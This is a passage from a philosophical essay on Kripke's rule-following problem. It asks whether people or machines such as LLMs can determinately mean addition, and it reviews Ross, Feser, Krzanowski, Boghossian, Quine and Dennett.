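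Pautz also imagines a community whose members have the same bodies, behaviour and sensory experiences as we do, but no cognitive phenomenology. Their philosophers would also say it was obvious that their thoughts had determinate content. According to Horgan and Graham, those philosophers would be wrong, so the fact that it seems obvious to us is only weak evidence that we are right. Pautz thinks that sensory experience is the source of all determinate content. He mentions that it might make some perceptual beliefs determinate while leaving beliefs about arithmetic radically indeterminate.

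Whether a machine could have the right experiences depends on which of these accounts is correct. If experiences consist in what a state does, a machine that functioned as Jones does would have them. If they are basic, some law must link them to physical things, and nobody knows whether that law covers machines. There is a clear reason to treat Jones differently from a functionally similar machine only if experiences are patterns of specifically biological activity. That is also the account on which an isolated piece of brain activity would be a thought about sums.

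### Copying hieroglyphs

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that an LLM would not necessarily understand its own output if it became conscious. Someone who can't read Egyptian hieroglyphs can consciously copy an inscription, drawing each sign on purpose, but the signs mean nothing to them, even if an Egyptologist can read the result. Krzanowski concludes that consciousness and goals together are not enough for meaning, and that a system also needs commitments that can be correct or incorrect for the system itself.

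This warning is useful because a conscious LLM might have experiences unrelated to its text, just as the copier may be thinking about lunch. But Horgan and Graham can accept it. They claim that the experience of thinking a particular thought settles that thought's content, not that any experience gives meaning to whatever one produces. The copier doesn't have the experience of understanding the inscription, but does have many other thoughts with content, such as thoughts about the pen and the shapes on the page.

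Krzanowski also argues that present LLMs have no commitment to truth, partly because a model trained on grammatical nonsense couldn't tell the difference and would output fluent nonsense. But a child who heard only nonsense wouldn't learn to mean anything by it either, and we don't conclude that children who hear English mean nothing. Krzanowski doesn't rule out that a sufficiently complex functional organisation could supply the missing commitment. So the hieroglyphs give no reason to deny meaning to a machine that functioned as people do.

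### Immaterial thought

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, offers an argument close to the one Ramos-Díaz later built on Stabler's wire:

1. Some thinking, such as adding, has one definite form and no other form incompatible with it.
2. No physical process has a definite form in this sense.
3. So such thinking is not wholly physical.

Ross illustrates the first premise with squaring. Someone can write "16" while adding, without squaring anything. Squaring 4 means carrying out an operation that already settles the square of every other number, including those too long to work out. A calculator's outputs, like those of Kripke's multiplying machine, fit more than one function. Kripke's sceptic would say that there is no fact about which function the calculator computes. Ross says that "the machine adds the way puppets walk", meaning that it computes none of them.

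Feser (2013) developed and defended Ross's argument in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*. Peter Dillard then criticised it, and Feser (2017) reported and answered his objections in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*. Dillard's first objection is that Ross shows at most that nobody can work out from the physical facts which function someone has in mind, and that those facts might still settle it. He compares mitosis, in which a dividing cell copies its chromosomes exactly, with "schmitosis", which is the same for the first 10ⁿ divisions and produces entirely different chromosomes after that. If n is large enough, every division that has ever happened fits both descriptions. But cells do undergo mitosis, and nobody thinks this makes cell division immaterial.

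Feser replies that the cases aren't parallel, because mitosis has no meaning. This is true, but Ross's second premise covers every physical process, and he applied it to falling bodies as well as calculators. He allowed that natural structures such as benzene rings are definite. If mitosis is definite too, Feser needs a reason why adding couldn't also be a definite physical process. The best reason seems to be that adding allows for mistakes. If cells began to produce different chromosomes, we could say that they had stopped undergoing mitosis without calling anything incorrect. What Jones means, however, has to determine which of her answers are wrong. But this is Kripke's original challenge to the physicalist, and anyone who thinks that Lewis or Millikan has met it will reject the second premise.

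The first premise, that human thought is determinate, is just as important. Ross argues that without determinate thought there would be no logic. A form of reasoning is valid only if it never leads from truth to falsehood, so people whose reasoning had no definite form couldn't reason validly. He also says that denying the premise is self-defeating, because a person needs a definite idea of adding to say that nobody really adds, and having that idea is already a determinate thought.

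Neither argument is decisive. Suppose Jones's "if" is indeterminate between its usual meaning and one that differs only in sentences too long for anyone to understand. Any argument short enough for her to give would be valid on both meanings or invalid on both. The denial needn't defeat itself either. Someone who says "Nobody's thought singles out addition from all the quus-like functions" may have no single function in mind, but if the denial is right, the sentence is true whichever of those functions "addition" stands for. Similarly, people who have no exact meaning for "bald" can deny that some exact number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else.

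Dillard made a different reply, which borrows an idea from Quine. People can be said to mean and understand things, in a minimal sense, as long as their words don't provoke "bizarreness reactions" such as blank stares. Feser objects that these reactions are a poor guide to logic. Beginners find it bizarre to argue that the sky is blue because either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue, and 2 + 2 isn't 5, but the argument is valid. Many of them accept the invalid argument that it is raining because the streets are wet, and the streets are wet if it is raining. Feser also points out that a stare needs interpreting as much as a word does. Both points are good, but they count only against this way of accepting indeterminacy and don't show that anyone's meaning is determinate.

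It is also unclear how an immaterial act would have plus, rather than some other function, as its content. Feser says that words and mental images always need something to connect them with their content, but that an act of pure understanding does not: "The thought just is its content." If a physicalist said this about a brain state, Feser would want to know how it could be true, so he should also explain how it could be true of an immaterial act.

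The argument treats people and machines in opposite ways. Ross says that the calculator doesn't add, because it is wholly physical, and that Jones isn't wholly physical, because she adds. That she adds is a premise, and that the machine doesn't is a conclusion. Jones may be sure of the premise in her own case, but she has to extend it to other people because they resemble her, and a functionally similar machine would resemble her too. (Dillard complained that Ross's view makes other people's thoughts unknowable. Feser's fair reply is that every theory of mind has this problem.)

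Feser's Aristotelian view of nature suggests a better reason for treating brains and machines differently. In a post on Kripke's lecture about machines, Feser considers the idea that nature contains purposes of its own, and that these could settle which program a brain is running. A machine's purposes come from its makers. But as he says, materialists would have to give up their whole conception of matter to accept this idea. Accepting it would also make Ross's conclusion less secure, because a brain that had such a purpose might add without anything immaterial.

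### Meaning as a basic fact

Kripke considered the reply that meaning addition is a basic state, neither a sensation nor a disposition. He called this reply desperate, and thought it left the nature of the state "completely mysterious" and didn't explain how Jones could be confident of being in it. He also saw a logical difficulty in conceiving of a finite state of mind that nobody could interpret in a quus-like way.

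Several philosophers think Kripke dismissed the idea of irreducible meaning facts too quickly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rule-following, Boghossian objected that Kripke needed to show what is wrong with irreducible facts about content, and never did. Boghossian himself is sympathetic to the view for the contents of thoughts but finds it implausible for the meanings of words. John McDowell rejects the logical difficulty because, he argues, it assumes that whatever is in Jones's mind is like a signpost, which has to be interpreted before anything can accord with it. If understanding "+" isn't like that, the sceptic has nothing to reinterpret. The entry answers a similar argument from Barry Stroud by pointing out that one can still ask what makes standards of correctness possible, whether or not understanding involves interpretation.

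Boghossian is right that a fact isn't suspect just because it is basic. Physicists don't explain an electron's charge by anything deeper, but they know how charge affects other things and how to detect it. Kripke's complaint is more serious if nobody can say how meaning affects other things or how to detect it, and this matters most for machines.

Some non-reductionists hold that facts about meaning supervene on physical facts, so an exact physical copy of Jones and her surroundings would mean what she means. Others, including Boghossian in his argument from finitude, deny that determinate meanings could supervene on physical facts. Neither view settles whether an LLM means anything, because an LLM isn't a physical copy of Jones.

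Non-reductionists do have positive accounts of meaning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes, but these are hard to apply to machines:

- Alexander Miller, drawing on McDowell, says that a person can follow a rule because others have trained her in a custom of following rules of that kind. Engineers train LLMs too, but Miller's notions of training and custom already involve meaning, so one would have to know whether an LLM's training was of that sort.
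- Claudine Verheggen, developing an argument of Davidson's, says that a thinker must have interacted with a second individual and with things in the world they share, and must be aware that she can be mistaken. A model trained only on text seems to fail the first condition. A robot that stacked boxes with a colleague might meet it, but whether the robot was aware of possible mistakes would be as hard to settle as whether it meant anything.
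- Crispin Wright says that what a person intends depends on her own best judgement about what she intends, and that the same may hold for meaning. A chatbot's "I mean addition" would count only if it expressed a judgement.

People learn what others mean by talking and doing things with them. Someone who worked beside a machine for years might come to understand it in the same way. A non-reductionist who discounted this evidence because the machine runs on statistics would be assuming a connection between meaning and mechanism. She would then have to explain why neurons can support meaning and statistical processes can't, since Jones's brain, seen from the outside, seems to need interpretation as much as any network does.

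### Accepting indeterminacy

Quine's view that reference is indeterminate applies to English speakers as much as to foreigners or machines. He held that whether an English speaker's "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to undetached parts of them is settled only relative to some way of translating the word.

Daniel Dennett reached a similar conclusion by comparing people with a drinks machine, which he described in 1987 as built to accept American quarters. A coin of the right size and weight puts the machine into a state, Q. If someone installs it in Panama because it also accepts a local coin, Q comes to indicate that coin. Whether Q is an accurate response or a mistake depends on what the machine is for, and there may be no answer while its function is changing. Dennett thought human states differ only in that natural selection, not an engineer, gave them their functions. He held that when those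 functions leave two interpretations open, no deeper fact decides between them. He was also a kind of interpretationist, because he thought that whether something has beliefs depends largely on how well attributing beliefs to it predicts what it does.

An obvious objection is that this makes claims we ordinarily accept untrue. If nothing settles whether Jones's "rabbit" refers to rabbits, it is hard to accept that she was talking about her pet rabbit when she said it was hungry. Quine can answer that we describe her in our own language, in which "rabbit" refers to rabbits, and that no other translation would lead to different predictions. Many people will feel that this misses something, as Searle did. But the feeling isn't strong evidence if Pautz's imagined community would have reason to say the same.

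Indeterminacy is easier to accept when it doesn't affect whether someone has made a mistake. Whether "gavagai" means rabbit or undetached rabbit part, a villager who calls it out when there is only a cat is wrong. The indeterminacy that comes from finitude is just as mild, since it doesn't affect everyday sums. But if nothing settles whether Smith's "28" was a mistake, the same is true of nearly all apparent mistakes, which is much harder to accept. Quine and Dennett therefore still need an account of error. Dennett bases his on biological function, so it faces the difficulties already seen with the frog's cells.

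A machine's states can be open to more interpretations than a person's. Suppose that a model has learned only from text, and that its states get their content only from their relations to one another. If we swap "left" and "right" throughout an interpretation of its states, along with everything that depends on them, the new interpretation may fit as well as the old one. The swap wouldn't work for Jones, who reaches with a particular hand when someone asks for her left one, or for a robot that did the same. So on Quine's and Dennett's approach, we have a reason to credit a text-only model with less determinate content than Jones has, but that reason is a difference in what the two can do. If a machine saw, counted and shopped as she does, its "+" would be open to the same interpretations as hers, and it would make no sense to ask whether only Jones or only the machine really meant addition.
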